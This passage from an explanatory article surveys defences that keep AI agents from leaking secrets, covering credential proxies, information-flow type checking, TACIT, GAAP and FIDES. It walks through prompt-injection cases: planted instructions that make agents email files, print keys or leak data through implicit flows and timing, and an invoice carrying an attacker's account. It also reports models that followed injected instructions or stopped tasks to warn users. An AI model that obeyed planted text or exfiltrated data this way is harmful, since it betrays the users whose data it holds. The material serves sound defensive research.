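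In return, most command-line programs that send their key in an HTTP request work with the vault unchanged, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. It lists Notion and Browserbase, a company that provides browsers for agents, among the users. A few programs fail because they check the key's format when they start and reject the placeholder. Others fail because they use the key to compute a signature for each request instead of sending it, as many Amazon cloud tools do, and a signature computed from the placeholder is invalid.

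Docker's sandboxes use a similar proxy on the user's computer. It overwrites the authorization header of requests to approved domains, and the agent typically finds only the text `proxy-managed` in place of the key. Docker documents cases where a real token enters the sandbox, for example when a user logs in from inside it with an agent that the proxy doesn't support.

There is little outside evidence on such systems. Pluto Security's *securing claude managed agents* reports that vault credentials never entered the sandbox. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports that another product, Corvic Security Vault, let agent code make authenticated calls without holding a reusable key, and that it sent no credentials to unrelated sites. Those experiments used read-only requests in an account the researchers had set up themselves.

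### How an unreadable key can still leak

An agent can leak a key even if it sees only a placeholder for it. Anthropic recommends listing the allowed hosts for each key, but a developer can also choose "unrestricted". According to Anthropic's *Credentials*, the network policy of the agent's environment is then the only limit on where the key can go, and Pluto Security found that this policy allows all outbound traffic by default. If both settings are open, a planted instruction could make the agent send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and Anthropic's system would replace it with the real key on the way.

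Even an approved service can return a secret to the agent. By default, Anthropic's system replaces the placeholder with the real key in both the headers and the body of a request. An agent that wrote the placeholder into a Notion page would therefore publish the real key there, and could then read it back. Developers can avoid this by allowing replacement only in headers. That setting doesn't help with services that exchange a stored secret for a temporary session token. The system only changes outgoing requests, so the new token arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises developers to make that exchange themselves and store the token in the vault.

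Some proxies also search responses for secrets. Varlock, which makes one such proxy, warns that its search misses keys that a service has shortened or encoded differently. It advises developers to assume that an agent can recover the secret from any host that sends credentials back, as some debugging and error pages do.

The broker or proxy also joins the trusted base, the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. CapSeal's trusted base includes the broker, its policy engine, its store of secrets, its log and the operating system's separation of processes. An attacker with administrator rights on the machine can read the keys from the broker's memory, so the design offers little protection if the agent itself runs with those rights. A single fault in the broker could also expose every key it holds. New security software is often less reliable than the older isolation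 systems around it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company's custom proxy was the part that failed when private files reached an outsider's account through an approved domain.

Even if the broker works perfectly and the agent can't access any other key, private data can still leave in a permitted call, as it did in the calendar invitation. The CapSeal capability above fixes the host and the format, but the agent can still put a customer's medical history in the message field. To prevent this, the broker would also have to track where the agent got the text.

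## Type checks that reject a forbidden connection before code runs

A broker checks only one request at a time, but a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, reads the whole program before any of it runs. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) describes a compiler that checks the paths by which data could move through a program and does not certify the program if it finds a forbidden one.

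### Certifying a program's flows

Every variable and file has a security class. The simplest policy has two classes, L for ordinary data and H for confidential data, and information may flow from L to H but not the reverse. For an assignment such as `c := a*2 + b`, the compiler takes the higher of `a`'s and `b`'s classes and checks that it may flow into the class of `c`.

A policy can have many more classes, as long as they form a lattice. This means that any two classes have a unique lowest class that both may flow into, written with the symbol ⊕, and a unique highest class that may flow into both, written with ⊗. If a statement computes y from x₁ to xₘ, the compiler only has to check that

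class(x₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(xₘ) → class(y)

where the arrow means "may flow into". It doesn't have to check each source separately.

Information can also flow without anyone copying it. Denning and Denning give this example, in which x is either 0 or 1:

```
y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0
```

Afterwards y equals x, although no statement assigns x to y. They call this an implicit flow. To catch it, the compiler compares the class of the condition with the classes of all the variables, y₁ to yₙ, that the conditional statement could change:

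class(x) → class(y₁) ⊗ … ⊗ class(yₙ)

A longer example in the paper reads 100 flags from a public file and 100 numbers from a confidential one. It counts the flags that are set, adds up the matching numbers, and writes the count, total and average to a confidential file. The compiler certifies this program, but it would reject a version that wrote the total to a public file. It would also reject one that raised the public count only when a confidential number was positive, because the count would then reveal something about the numbers.

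The compiler rejects some harmless programs. No checker can reject exactly the programs that leak, because it would have to work out whether an arbitrary computation ever stops, which is impossible in general. Denning and Denning therefore have the compiler reject any program whose text contains a forbidden flow, even if that flow could never happen. For example, if z may not flow into y, the compiler rejects a program containing `if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z`, although the assignment can never run. But they prove that every program the compiler certifies is secure.

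Their method covered only sequential programs that always finish. *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* later turned the checks into typing rules and proved them sound. Compilers already use types to reject mistakes such as dividing a number by a word, so the type checker can also verify a rule about secrets.

### Why the agent has to write a program

The usual agent loop has no program to certify before it runs, because the model chooses each call after reading the last result. In the Pacman case, the private data passed from the reading step to the pull request through the language model. To be safe, a checker would have to assume that every result flows into every later call.

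Many agents now write short programs that combine several tool calls, partly because this uses fewer tokens. Such a program might read a private file into one variable and a public issue into another, then pass one of them to the function that opens a pull request. Before the program runs, a compiler can determine which variable it passes.

This works only if the model that writes the program hasn't already read the secret. Denning and Denning put every constant in a program's text in the lowest security class, which is reasonable when a programmer types the constant without knowing any confidential data. But if an agent prints a salary into its conversation, the model can write it into its next program as a constant, and the compiler will treat it as public. The secret therefore has to stay out of the conversation as well as out of the wrong function call.

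### How TACIT tracks capabilities in types

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, an MCP server that gives the agent a tool for running programs in Scala, a general-purpose programming language. The compiler checks each program the agent submits, and TACIT runs only those that pass. TACIT treats the cloud-hosted model as a potential attacker, so its guarantee doesn't depend on whether a bad program comes from an injection, a mistake or a hostile provider.

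The programs use object capabilities, like those described earlier, for files, network connections and other resources. Most languages with object capabilities check them only at run time. Scala has an experimental feature called capture checking, which also puts them in types. The type of a function that takes some text and writes it to the file `f` is

```
String ->{f} Unit
```

The function takes a `String` and returns `Unit`, meaning no useful value. The braces contain the capture set, which lists the capabilities that the function might use. A function of type `String -> Unit`, with no braces, is pure, meaning it holds no capabilities. The compiler infers most capture sets. A set may include a capability that the function never uses, but it can't omit one that the function does use.

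When a program reads a file from a directory marked as classified, it gets the contents in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent cannot open the wrapper. It can only pass a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the contents and wraps the result again. `map` accepts only pure functions.

Suppose Alex asks the agent to summarise a confidential incident report. The compiler accepts this program:

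```scala
requestFileSystem("/work") {
  val report  = readClassified("/work/secret/incident.txt")
  val request = report.map(text => s"Summarise this: $text")
  val summary = chat(request)
  writeClassified("/work/secret/summary.txt", summary)
}
```

The function inside `map` only puts two words in front of the report, so its capture set is empty. `chat` sends the wrapped request to a second language model, a local one that Alex trusts, and wraps the answer. `writeClassified` takes wrapped text and blocks writes to files outside the classified directories at run time.

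A planted instruction might instead make the agent try to print a key:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/work") {
  val key = readClassified("/work/secret/github.txt")
  key.map(k => println(k))
}
```

Printing requires a capability for input and output. The function passed to `map` therefore has a type like `String ->{io} Unit`, while `map` requires `String -> Unit`. The types don't match, so the compiler rejects the program and TACIT never reads the file. This check doesn't depend on the file's contents or the agent's reason for printing them. Agents in the experiments submitted code much like this and got this error.

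Other ways to leak the key also fail. The function for sending data to a website takes plain text, so the compiler won't let the agent pass it a wrapped key. If the agent converts the wrapper to text first, it gets only `Classified(****)`. A function passed to `map` that opens a network connection needs the same capability as one that prints, so it isn't pure either.

Like its 1977 predecessor, this checker rejects some harmless programs. One agent tried to save classified recommendations by writing them from inside `map` to a file in the secrets directory, where the data was apparently allowed to go. The compiler rejected the program because writing to a file isn't pure. The agent could have used `writeClassified` instead.

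Types also limit how long a capability lasts. `requestFileSystem` creates a handle for the files in one directory, passes it to the block of code in braces, and cancels it when the block ends. If code inside the block tries to return a function that uses the handle later, the function's type would have to list the handle in its capture set. The handle has no meaning outside the block, so the compiler rejects the result. It rejected one agent's program for this reason when the program tried to return a list of file entries. Handles for networks and outside commands work the same way. However, the agent's own code names the directory or website it wants, and a later program can request a new handle. Odersky and colleagues suggest adding checks and logs to these requests, but leave that to future work.

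To keep secrets from the cloud model, TACIT has two output channels. One goes back to the model and the other only to the user's screen. When a program prints ordinary text, both channels carry it. When it prints a classified summary, the user sees the summary and the model gets `Classified(****)`. If the user then asks how long the summary is, the agent can compute the length with `map` and print it, and again only the user sees the result.

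### What the language must guarantee

Scala is not the only language that could support such a system, but Odersky and colleagues argue that any alternative must have three properties.

*Capability safety* means that code can't forge a capability or hide that it uses one. Ordinary Scala doesn't have this property because it lets a programmer override the compiler with an unchecked cast, which could relabel a function that uses the network as pure. Reflection also lets a running program inspect and call parts of itself that the compiler hasn't checked. So the agent's code has to compile in a restricted "safe mode" that bans both.

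*Capability completeness* means that every action that matters for safety requires a capability. If an old library function could write to a file without one, the agent could call it inside `map` and the compiler would still classify the code as pure. Safe mode therefore allows library code only if it follows the same restrictions or if a programmer has vouched for it.

A pure function can still leak a secret if it crashes with an error message that contains it, and a language can't ban crashes, because any program may divide by zero or run out of memory. TACIT catches errors at run time and can wrap them like other classified values. This makes debugging harder. In one experiment, when a function failed inside `map`, the agent got no error message and the user got an empty result, so agents were instructed to return a message such as "No matching file found" instead.

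*Local purity* means that the language can require a particular function to use no capabilities, or only certain ones, while the rest of the program reads files and sends messages. Without it, the system would have to ban all output from any program that reads a secret, including the `writeClassified` call above. Haskell can separate pure functions from the rest but has no built-in object capabilities, while older capability languages such as E don't track capabilities in types.

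A sandbox can't enforce rules this detailed, because it only controls which files and websites a whole process can reach. An agent that may read a contract and contact its cloud model can send the contract to the model without breaking the sandbox's rules. TACIT would allow each action but reject a program that combines them to send the contract to the model.

### Tests with and without types

To test TACIT, Odersky and colleagues set up a software project with a directory of API keys, a database and classified documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. Some injections were disguised as system messages or described the secrets as only test data, and others included Scala code ready to run. In another 11 trials, the user's own request was malicious. Five of these requests were direct requests for the secrets, and six used a false story,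 such as an administrator urgently needing to replace credentials. They ran each model through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them in plain text.

| Model | Secrets | Leaks in 120 injection trials | Leaks in 11 malicious requests | Trials without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Wrapped | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain | 0 | 2 | 98.5% |
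| MiniMax M2.5 | Wrapped | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Plain | 3 | 8 | 91.6% |

Sonnet resisted all 120 injections even without the types, so its whole improvement comes from two of the 11 malicious requests. Eight of MiniMax's 11 leaks also came from malicious requests. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that types help a well-trained model resist injections of this kind, but better evidence that they help when the user makes the malicious request, which is when a model has the most reason to comply.

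As with CapSeal, the design almost guarantees the zeros for wrapped secrets. The trials mainly confirm that the wrapper worked against attacks that try to persuade a model. An attacker who knew about TACIT would more likely look for a bug in the compiler or the library, and none of the paper's attacks seems to do that.

The wrapper didn't lower completion rates on the ordinary tasks. Sonnet completed 99.2% of them with wrapped secrets and 83.3% with plain ones, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with wrapped secrets and 88.3% with plain ones. Sonnet's large gain may be due to the test setup. It often ran out of time or turns, and when it detected an injection it sometimes stopped to warn the user instead of completing the task.

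Separate experiments tested whether agents perform worse when they write Scala. The experiments used τ²-bench, which simulates customers who want to change a flight or return a purchase. Three models attempted each task ten times with ordinary tool calls and ten times with Scala programs.

| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, Scala | Retail, tool calls | Retail, Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
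| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

Scala was slightly better every time. Odersky and colleagues credit the compiler's error messages and the fact that tools returned structured values instead of raw text. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults to repair, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five faults. They think MiniMax solved fewer with TACIT because repairing software involves many shell commands, which are less natural to write through TACIT's interface.

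Agents rarely had trouble with the compiler. In τ²-bench, between 0.32% and 7.93% of programs needed another attempt, depending on the model and domain, and those needed 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. Many of the errors were ordinary mistakes, such as forgetting that a dollar sign can have a special meaning in Scala strings. The airline and retail tools returned customer records as plain values without a wrapper, so these results show that models can write typed Scala but provide little evidence of how well they work with data they can't read.

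AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark of prompt injections in banking, office, chat and travel tasks. The TACIT port of it wrapped emails, files, chat messages and reviews. None of 963 injection trials succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one succeeded with OpenAI's o4-mini. In the successful attack, the user had asked for a booking at one hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in the first one's reviews. The agent booked the correct hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and AgentDojo counts an attack as successful if the other hotel's name appears. The type system did not reject this because it allowed public reviews to reach the user.

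TACIT's utility results were less impressive. Odersky and colleagues call them comparable to the published results of CaMeL, which labels data while an agent's program runs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro they mostly were, except in travel, where TACIT completed 64.3% of tasks and CaMeL 1.4%. With o4-mini, TACIT completed fewer of the office tasks than CaMeL (52.9% versus 81.4%) and fewer of the chat tasks (47.6% versus 68.6%).

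The port also may not have tested the type system's main guarantee. According to its instructions, any side effect inside a `map` function runs immediately, so agents should put such actions where they want them to happen. This suggests that a function could send an email from inside `map`, which the purity rule is supposed to forbid. If so, the attacks failed mainly because the agent never read the injected text, not because the compiler checked where the text went. An agent that wrote a bad program for some other reason could still have emailed a private file to the wrong person.

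### What a well-typed program can still leak

A pure function can't send a message, but it can take a long time. The compiler would accept this line, where `slowSum` is a long calculation that uses no capabilities:

```scala
key.map(k => if k.startsWith("a") then slowSum() else 0)
```

The cloud model's provider can measure how long the tool takes to respond, and so learn whether the key starts with "a". The provider can learn the same thing if the program never finishes for one answer. Repeating this with different tests could expose the whole key. Odersky and colleagues explicitly leave out such timing and termination channels, and Denning and Denning left covert channels to run-time controls too.

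Outside commands are probably the more practical weakness. If the agent's program starts another program, the Scala compiler can't check what the second one does. It might read a secret file directly and return the contents as ordinary text. TACIT lets the agent run only commands that the agent has named in a request, and its strict mode blocks commands such as `cat`, which prints files. The paper recommends allowing only specific safe commands and gives `git diff` and `sbt` as examples. But `git diff` prints changed lines from any file that Git tracks, including a secret one, and `sbt`, a build tool, runs code from the project's build files, which a coding agent can often edit. The paper also advises running TACIT inside a sandbox. That seems necessary given these risks, and the sandbox would have to stop these commands from reading the secret files.

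The guarantee also depends on a fairly large trusted base, which includes the compiler, TACIT's library, the system that runs the compiled code, and the local language model. The model must not retain information from one document when it answers questions about another, which the type checker can't verify. Computer-checked proofs exist for the core of capture checking, but nobody has yet proved that safe mode as a whole provides capability safety and local purity.

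A company also has to write the typed interfaces. The reusable part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and someone who understands capture checking has to write or maintain it. The τ²-bench interfaces needed a few hundred more lines each, about as many as the tool descriptions they replaced. An agent could draft these for a person to review before use. This isn't much work for a company with a dozen tools, but it would be for a whole directory of MCP servers, because an ordinary schema doesn't indicate which results are secret.

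Types don't restrict actions that involve no secrets. An agent with permission to write in a project can still follow an instruction on a web page and delete the wrong file. TACIT's library also has only two levels, classified and unclassified, so it can't express the rule Alex needed in the sales example. A wrapper that stopped the agent from sending the figures to Marco would also stop it from sending them to Priya.

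### Permissions for each item and recipient

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system in which the user sets a permission for each pair of data item and outside party. For example, a user might let an airline have their date of birth but not their home address. GAAP is designed to enforce these permissions without relying on the model, its provider or the prompt to be trustworthy, even if earlier text in the conversation contains an attacker's instructions.

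Suppose Alex asks the agent to check in for a flight.

1. GAAP sends the model Alex's request, the tool descriptions and the names of stored items, such as "date of birth", but not their values.
2. The model writes a program that looks up the items and passes them to the airline's tool.
3. GAAP tracks each value from the lookup to the tool call, including anything the program computes from it.
4. Before the call, GAAP looks for a permission for each item and the airline. If there isn't one, it asks Alex and usually saves the answer.
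5. If Alex agrees, GAAP makes the call and records the disclosure in a log. It marks the airline's reply as possibly containing the items that the airline has received.

The log lets GAAP detect a route that checking a single program would miss. For example, Alex's passport number might go to the airline in March, and in April an agent might download a booking confirmation and email it to someone. GAAP checks the log and prompts the user about the passport number too.

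By default, GAAP must treat a service's reply as if it might contain anything the service has ever received, and treat all the people someone can email as one outside party. Its developers therefore wrote short annotations for each tool. The email annotation makes each address a separate party, so GAAP can request permission to send `feedback.txt` to a particular person instead of permission to share all files with the email server. The annotation for a food-ordering tool specifies that the reply may repeat the order but never the password. GAAP relies on these annotations being correct, so a mistake in one could hide a leak.

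Sometimes the model has to read a result before it can decide what to do next. GAAP treats this as a disclosure to the model's provider, and that also needs Alex's permission. Any program the model writes afterwards inherits the marks of everything the model has read. This handles typed-in constants differently from TACIT. If Alex lets the model see a salary, GAAP treats everything the model writes afterwards as possibly containing that salary.

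In the April 2026 version, the model wrote its programs in Python, and GAAP analysed each program before running it. In a later revision, the model writes plans in a small language designed for GAAP, and an interpreter tracks the data as each plan runs. Stanley and colleagues kept a Python version for comparison, but they describe its tracking as incomplete because the available analysis tools for Python have gaps. This supports using a language designed or restricted for checking. Both versions check permissions only when the program reaches a tool call, so GAAP can carry out part of a task before stopping at a forbidden call, whereas TACIT rejects the whole program in advance.

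Stanley and colleagues tested the revision with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 tasks, using 48 tools from 10 MCP servers. They tried seven attacks on every task, and none succeeded against GAAP. All seven succeeded on at least some tasks against an unprotected agent. Five succeeded against an agent with a second language model that judged each call, and five against Conseca, a system in which an isolated model writes a policy for each task. Stanley and colleagues estimate that only about 64 of the 140 combinations of task and attack gave the attack a chance to work. An attack involving discount coupons, for example, applied to just two tasks.

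One of the attacks was an implicit flow of the kind Denning and Denning described. The attacker planted an instruction for the agent to call one tool if the user had diabetes and another if not. Neither call contained medical data, but anyone who could see which tool the agent called would learn whether the user had diabetes. The judging model and Conseca had trouble with this attack, probably because each call looks harmless by itself.

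GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than the unprotected agent. It did about as well on AgentDojo and about 10% worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks change more as the agent works. In both benchmarks, the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so the scores don't account for tasks that a cautious user would have blocked.

Some failures came from planning too early. One plan had a separate model find the latest email about resetting a password, but the model chose a message from an unsafe sender, and the plan had no step for questioning that choice. GAAP doesn't try to prevent such errors unless they disclose private data. Another plan prohibited repeating a purchase request, so it failed when the shop asked for a one-time code and a second attempt.

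Planning is also slow and expensive. On the two benchmarks, GAAP took an average of 188 seconds per task, compared with 28 for the unprotected agent, and cost 2.9 times as much. Much of the extra cost came from writing plan branches that never ran.

GAAP also requires the user to answer permission questions. Across 100 tasks, 80 of which were variations on the original 20, it asked an average of 1.5 questions per task, compared with 3.8 without saved permissions. One early task needed 57 questions without reusing answers and 7 with reuse. Conseca asked only 0.2 per task, but it often judged a disclosure safe without asking the user. GAAP guarantees only that disclosures match the user's answers, so if Alex gets tired of the questions and approves sending Priya's figures to Marco, GAAP will send them.

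## Labels that follow data and decide each tool call

TACIT and GAAP rely on a program that the agent writes first. An ordinary agent writes no such program, so the application must track where data came from while the agent runs. The usual method is information-flow control (IFC), a set of rules on where data and everything derived from it may go.

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning distinguished two ways to assign a security class to a file or variable. With static binding, the class is fixed, and the system refuses to write a secret to a public file. With dynamic binding, the system allows the write and reclassifies the file. An agent's conversation suits dynamic binding because it starts with no secrets and becomes more restricted as tools return their results. People and outside destinations need fixed classes because otherwise, as Denning notes, an unclassified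 user could raise their own clearance by opening a top-secret file.

### The order and the join

Denning argues that any consistent "may flow into" relation between classes is a partial order. Data may stay in its class, so A → A. If data may move from A to B and from B to C, it may also move from A to C, since a program could otherwise get around a ban on A → C by copying the data through B. If A and B may each flow into the other, they are the same class.

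When a program combines data of classes A and B, the result gets their join, A ⊕ B, the least restrictive class that both may flow into. If a program could store a + b in a variable that isn't allowed to hold a, it could set b to zero and store a there anyway, so the class of the sum must be at least as restrictive as the class of a. A class more restrictive than the join would also be safe, but it would block uses that the rules for a and b both allow.

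For an agent, a convenient confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. A label with fewer readers is stricter, and the join of two labels is the intersection of their sets. Costa and colleagues give the example of a document x that A, B and C may read and a document y that B, C and D may read. Only B and C may read text that draws on both, because only they could already read both documents.

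| Person | May read x | May read y | May read text based on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | Yes | No |

The combined text gets the label {B, C}. The agent may send it to B, to C or to both, but not to a group that includes anyone else.

The same calculation settles the case of Alex's unanswered mail. Priya's message with the sales figures has the readers {Alex, Priya}, and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}. A reply that the agent writes after reading both has the label

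{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so it can't go to Marco unless someone reviews it. If Priya had copied Marco in, Microsoft points out, the label would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have replied on its own.

However, the label {Alex} also rules out an unreviewed reply to Priya, even one that only thanks her for the preview. The software can't determine which parts of a conversation influenced a model's output, so it treats the output as if all of them did. Over a long session this causes label creep, in which labels build up until they block ordinary actions. Costa and colleagues mention research on finding which messages affected a response and generating it again from those alone, but FIDES, the system they built, doesn't do that.

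An integrity label records how much the software trusts the data's origin. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. A finer version lists everyone who might have written the data. The join of two such labels is the union of their lists, not the intersection. If A, B or C could have written x, and B, C or D could have written y, any of the four could have influenced data that combines x and y.

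Most systems for agents keep both labels as a pair and join each part separately. In the Pacman case, the planted issue came from a public repository, so its label is (untrusted, public). Microsoft treats files from the user's private repositories as (trusted, private). After the agent reads both, its conversation is labeled (untrusted, private), and a policy can forbid an agent in that state from posting anywhere public, which stops the pull request containing the salary. The agent may still write to a private repository, so a developer can bring a fix from the public project into a private one. Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session would have prevented that.

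### One pass through the loop

FIDES adds these labels to the ordinary agent loop. In the attack described earlier, Alex asks the agent to send a manager a summary of recent project emails, and one email contains an instruction to send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. Without FIDES's further refinements, the loop runs as follows.

1. Alex's request enters the conversation with the label (trusted, anyone).
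2. The model proposes a call to the mail tool. The proposal inherits the conversation's label. Reading mail changes nothing, so the policy allows it.
3. The tool returns the emails with labels attached. The readers of each email are its sender and recipients, and the outsider's email is untrusted. Together the emails have the label (untrusted, Alex).
4. The application adds the emails to the conversation and joins their label with the existing one. The conversation is now (untrusted, Alex).
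5. The model reads the conversation, follows the planted instruction and proposes to send the top email to the outside address. The proposed call and each of its arguments get the label (untrusted, Alex).
6. Before running the call, the application checks it against the policy for the mail tool. The decision to send came from an untrusted conversation, and the recipient isn't a permitted reader. The application refuses.

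When a call passes, the tool's output and anything the tool writes get the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read. If the agent saves notes on the emails to a file and opens the file the next day, the notes still carry the restriction.

In the formal version of FIDES, a refusal ends the run. In the tests, the model instead got a message that the policy had blocked its call, and it could try something else. Microsoft's later versions can also ask the user, through a dialog that names the people who would gain access.

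The check in step 6 runs before the tool does, so it can miss private data that the tool itself reads. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. If the conversation has touched nothing private so far, a check of the conversation and the arguments allows the call. The ledger's label arrives with the result, after the email has been sent. In APPA, each tool declares in advance what labels its results will have, and the system joins those into the conversation's label before it checks the recipient. This works only if the declaration is accurate.

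### Two policies

Costa and colleagues check tool calls against two policies. The trusted-action policy allows a consequential call, such as a payment or a deletion, only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. The permitted-flow policy allows a call that sends data only if every recipient may read that data.

The trusted-action policy alone doesn't stop a leak that involves no untrusted text. For example, a company's payroll database is trusted and confidential. If Alex asks the agent to send a salary table to Sam in payroll and the model picks a different Sam, who works for a supplier, the policy allows the call because every part of it is trusted.

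The permitted-flow policy would catch that mistake. It limits what an injection can disclose but doesn't prevent the injection. On its own, it would not stop a planted instruction to delete Alex's files or change a password, because neither action discloses anything. It also would not stop an attacker from using the agent to send false information to people who are entitled to read it.

Requiring both policies for everything would be safest but would also block much ordinary work. FIDES used three settings in its experiments.

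| Setting | Examples of tools |
|---|---|
| Trusted decision required | Sending money, changing a password, deleting a file, booking a hotel |
| Either permitted readers or a trusted decision | Sending an email, posting a chat message, creating a calendar event |
| Both | Adding participants to a calendar event |

The either-or setting is a form of robust declassification. If the conversation is trusted and the user asks the agent to send something to a new person, Costa and colleagues assume that the user intended it and that no attacker could have caused it.

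A model could have caused it by mistake, though. Suppose Alex's company treats mail from colleagues as trusted, which seems reasonable. The agent reads Priya's and Marco's messages, the conversation stays trusted, and under the either-or setting the sales figures can go to Marco without a review. Microsoft's sample policy for sending chat messages has the same structure, allowing any message from a trusted context before checking who is in the channel. To get the result in Microsoft's example, a company would have to enforce only the permitted-flow policy or treat colleagues' mail as untrusted.

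### Passing on text without reading it

In the loop above, the refusal in step 6 stopped the attack, but it would also have stopped Alex's task. Once the untrusted emails were in the conversation, the agent could no longer make a trusted decision to send the manager a summary.

FIDES avoids this by hiding such results from the model. It stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to read the top three emails and forward them to someone as a chat message. An ordinary agent makes two calls:

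```
read_emails(number=3)
send_message(to=user, message="...the text of the emails...")
```

With variables, the calls are almost the same:

```
read_emails(number=3)            (the model sees only #read_emails_0)
send_message(to=user, message=#read_emails_0)
```

Just before the second call runs, the application replaces the name with the text. The model composed the call without reading the emails, so their contents could not have influenced its choice of tool or recipient.

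| | Ordinary agent | Agent with variables |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation after reading the mail | Untrusted | Trusted |
| Decision to send, and recipient | Untrusted | Trusted |
| Message text | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Result, if only the decision and recipient must be trusted | Blocked | Allowed |

The text keeps its own label inside the variable. If the recipient isn't among the emails' readers, a strict permitted-flow check still fails.

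FIDES hides part of a tool result only if including it would make the conversation's label stricter. For example, the model might see a list of emails with the dates visible and variables in place of the subjects and bodies. In the experiments, only integrity labels triggered hiding. Confidential but trusted text stayed visible to the model, so protecting it depended on the policies.

TACIT's `Classified` wrapper is similar, but a compiler ensures in advance that the agent's program can't open it. A FIDES agent can open a variable at any time, and the conversation then takes on the variable's label.

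Unlike forwarding, summarising requires a model to understand the text. FIDES therefore uses a second language model with no tools, which reads the hidden emails and puts its summary in another variable. Willison proposed this arrangement, called the Dual LLM pattern, in 2023. A planted instruction can still spoil the summary, for example by telling the second model to leave it empty, but it can't cause a tool call.

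Some tasks, however, require the agent to read data before it can choose its next call. If Alex asks it to do whatever is on today's to-do list, for example, it can't proceed without reading the list. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data dependent. For these, the main model can open the variable and take on the stricter label or, in some cases, receive only a yes-or-no answer from the second model.

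Hiding text from the main model also doesn't make the text true. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an invoice with an attacker's bank account on it. The user asks the agent to pay the invoice, the agent correctly decides to pay it, and the money goes to the attacker. As Costa and colleagues define it, the trusted-action policy would block the payment because the account number is an untrusted argument. But the version they tested checked only whether the decision was trusted, so an agent could pass the account number to the payment tool in a variable and the policy would allow the payment.

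### What the choice of action gives away

An agent can also leak a secret through the implicit flows that Denning and Denning described. Suppose a confidential file records whether a takeover has been approved, and an agent could run either of these lines:

```
publish(status)
if status = "approved" then refresh_public_page()
```

The first copies the secret into public view. The second sends no data, but anyone who knows the rule can infer the answer from the time of the page's last refresh.

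Costa and colleagues show that their tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, which rules out direct copying of this kind but not the conditional refresh. Let g be the combined effect of the steps that the agent actually took, as a function of the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that for any two sets of stored data d₁ and d₂ that differ only in their confidential parts,

g(d₁) and g(d₂) have the same public parts.

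The test keeps the steps the same, changes the secret, and checks whether anything public changes. `publish(status)` fails because its public output changes with the secret. The conditional line passes whether or not the agent refreshed the page. If it did, the step was just "refresh the page", which has the same effect whatever the file contains. If it didn't, there was no step to compare.

Each decision may leak only a little information this way, but the leaks add up. Ten visible yes-or-no decisions can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, enough to reveal a three-digit number. The attack on GAAP leaked information in the same way, by calling one tool for a diabetic user and another for everyone else. FIDES would stop that attack if both tools counted as consequential, because the instruction was untrusted. If the calls were read-only but visible to an outsider, such as visits to two web pages,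 the trusted-action policy wouldn't apply.

Run-time labels have particular trouble with actions that an agent doesn't take. Denning reproduces a short program by the computer scientist J. S. Fenton that exploits this, where a is secret and b and c start out public:

```
b := c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

The system raises a variable's label whenever secret information flows into it, and it takes account of the condition that led to the assignment.

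| Secret a | After the second line | After the third line |
|---|---|---|
| true | c is false and still public, because nothing ran | b becomes true and stays public, because c was public |
| false | c is true and now secret | b is false and still public, because nothing ran |

Either way, b ends up equal to a, with a public label. This happens because when a is true, the system never reaches the assignment that would have raised the label of c. Denning's solution has a compiler find every variable that a branch could change and raise its label whether or not the branch runs. An ordinary agent has no program text that a compiler could check for the branches not taken.

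Even a refusal can carry information. Denning observes that a program that knows a secret number could deliberately commit that many violations, and the program's owner could count them in the log. For an agent, this matters only if the attacker can see which calls the application refused.

Non-interference is a stronger property that would close these routes. It compares whole runs, including runs in which a different secret leads the agent to take different steps, and requires everything public to come out the same. A model reads the entire conversation and may base any decision on any part of it, so Costa and colleagues argue that guaranteeing non-interference would essentially require the application to forbid every publicly visible action once the agent has read anything confidential. If Alex's agent opened the salary file, for example, it couldn't book a dentist's appointment afterward.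 Web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, provide only explicit secrecy for the same reason.

An agent that writes its whole plan in advance is in a better position, since the plan shows the branches. Girrens and Wang's SPA has a model write a complete plan for each request in a small language. It carries both kinds of label through every step, including conditional ones, and rejects the plan if any flow breaks the policy. In their tests on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, but turning the labels on reduced the share of tasks completed when no attack was present from 53% to 29%. They attribute most of this loss to the integrity rules rather than to branch tracking. Many legitimate tasks involve acting on a value from outside, such as the account number on a genuine invoice, and SPA won't pass such a value to a sensitive tool.

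### FIDES on AgentDojo

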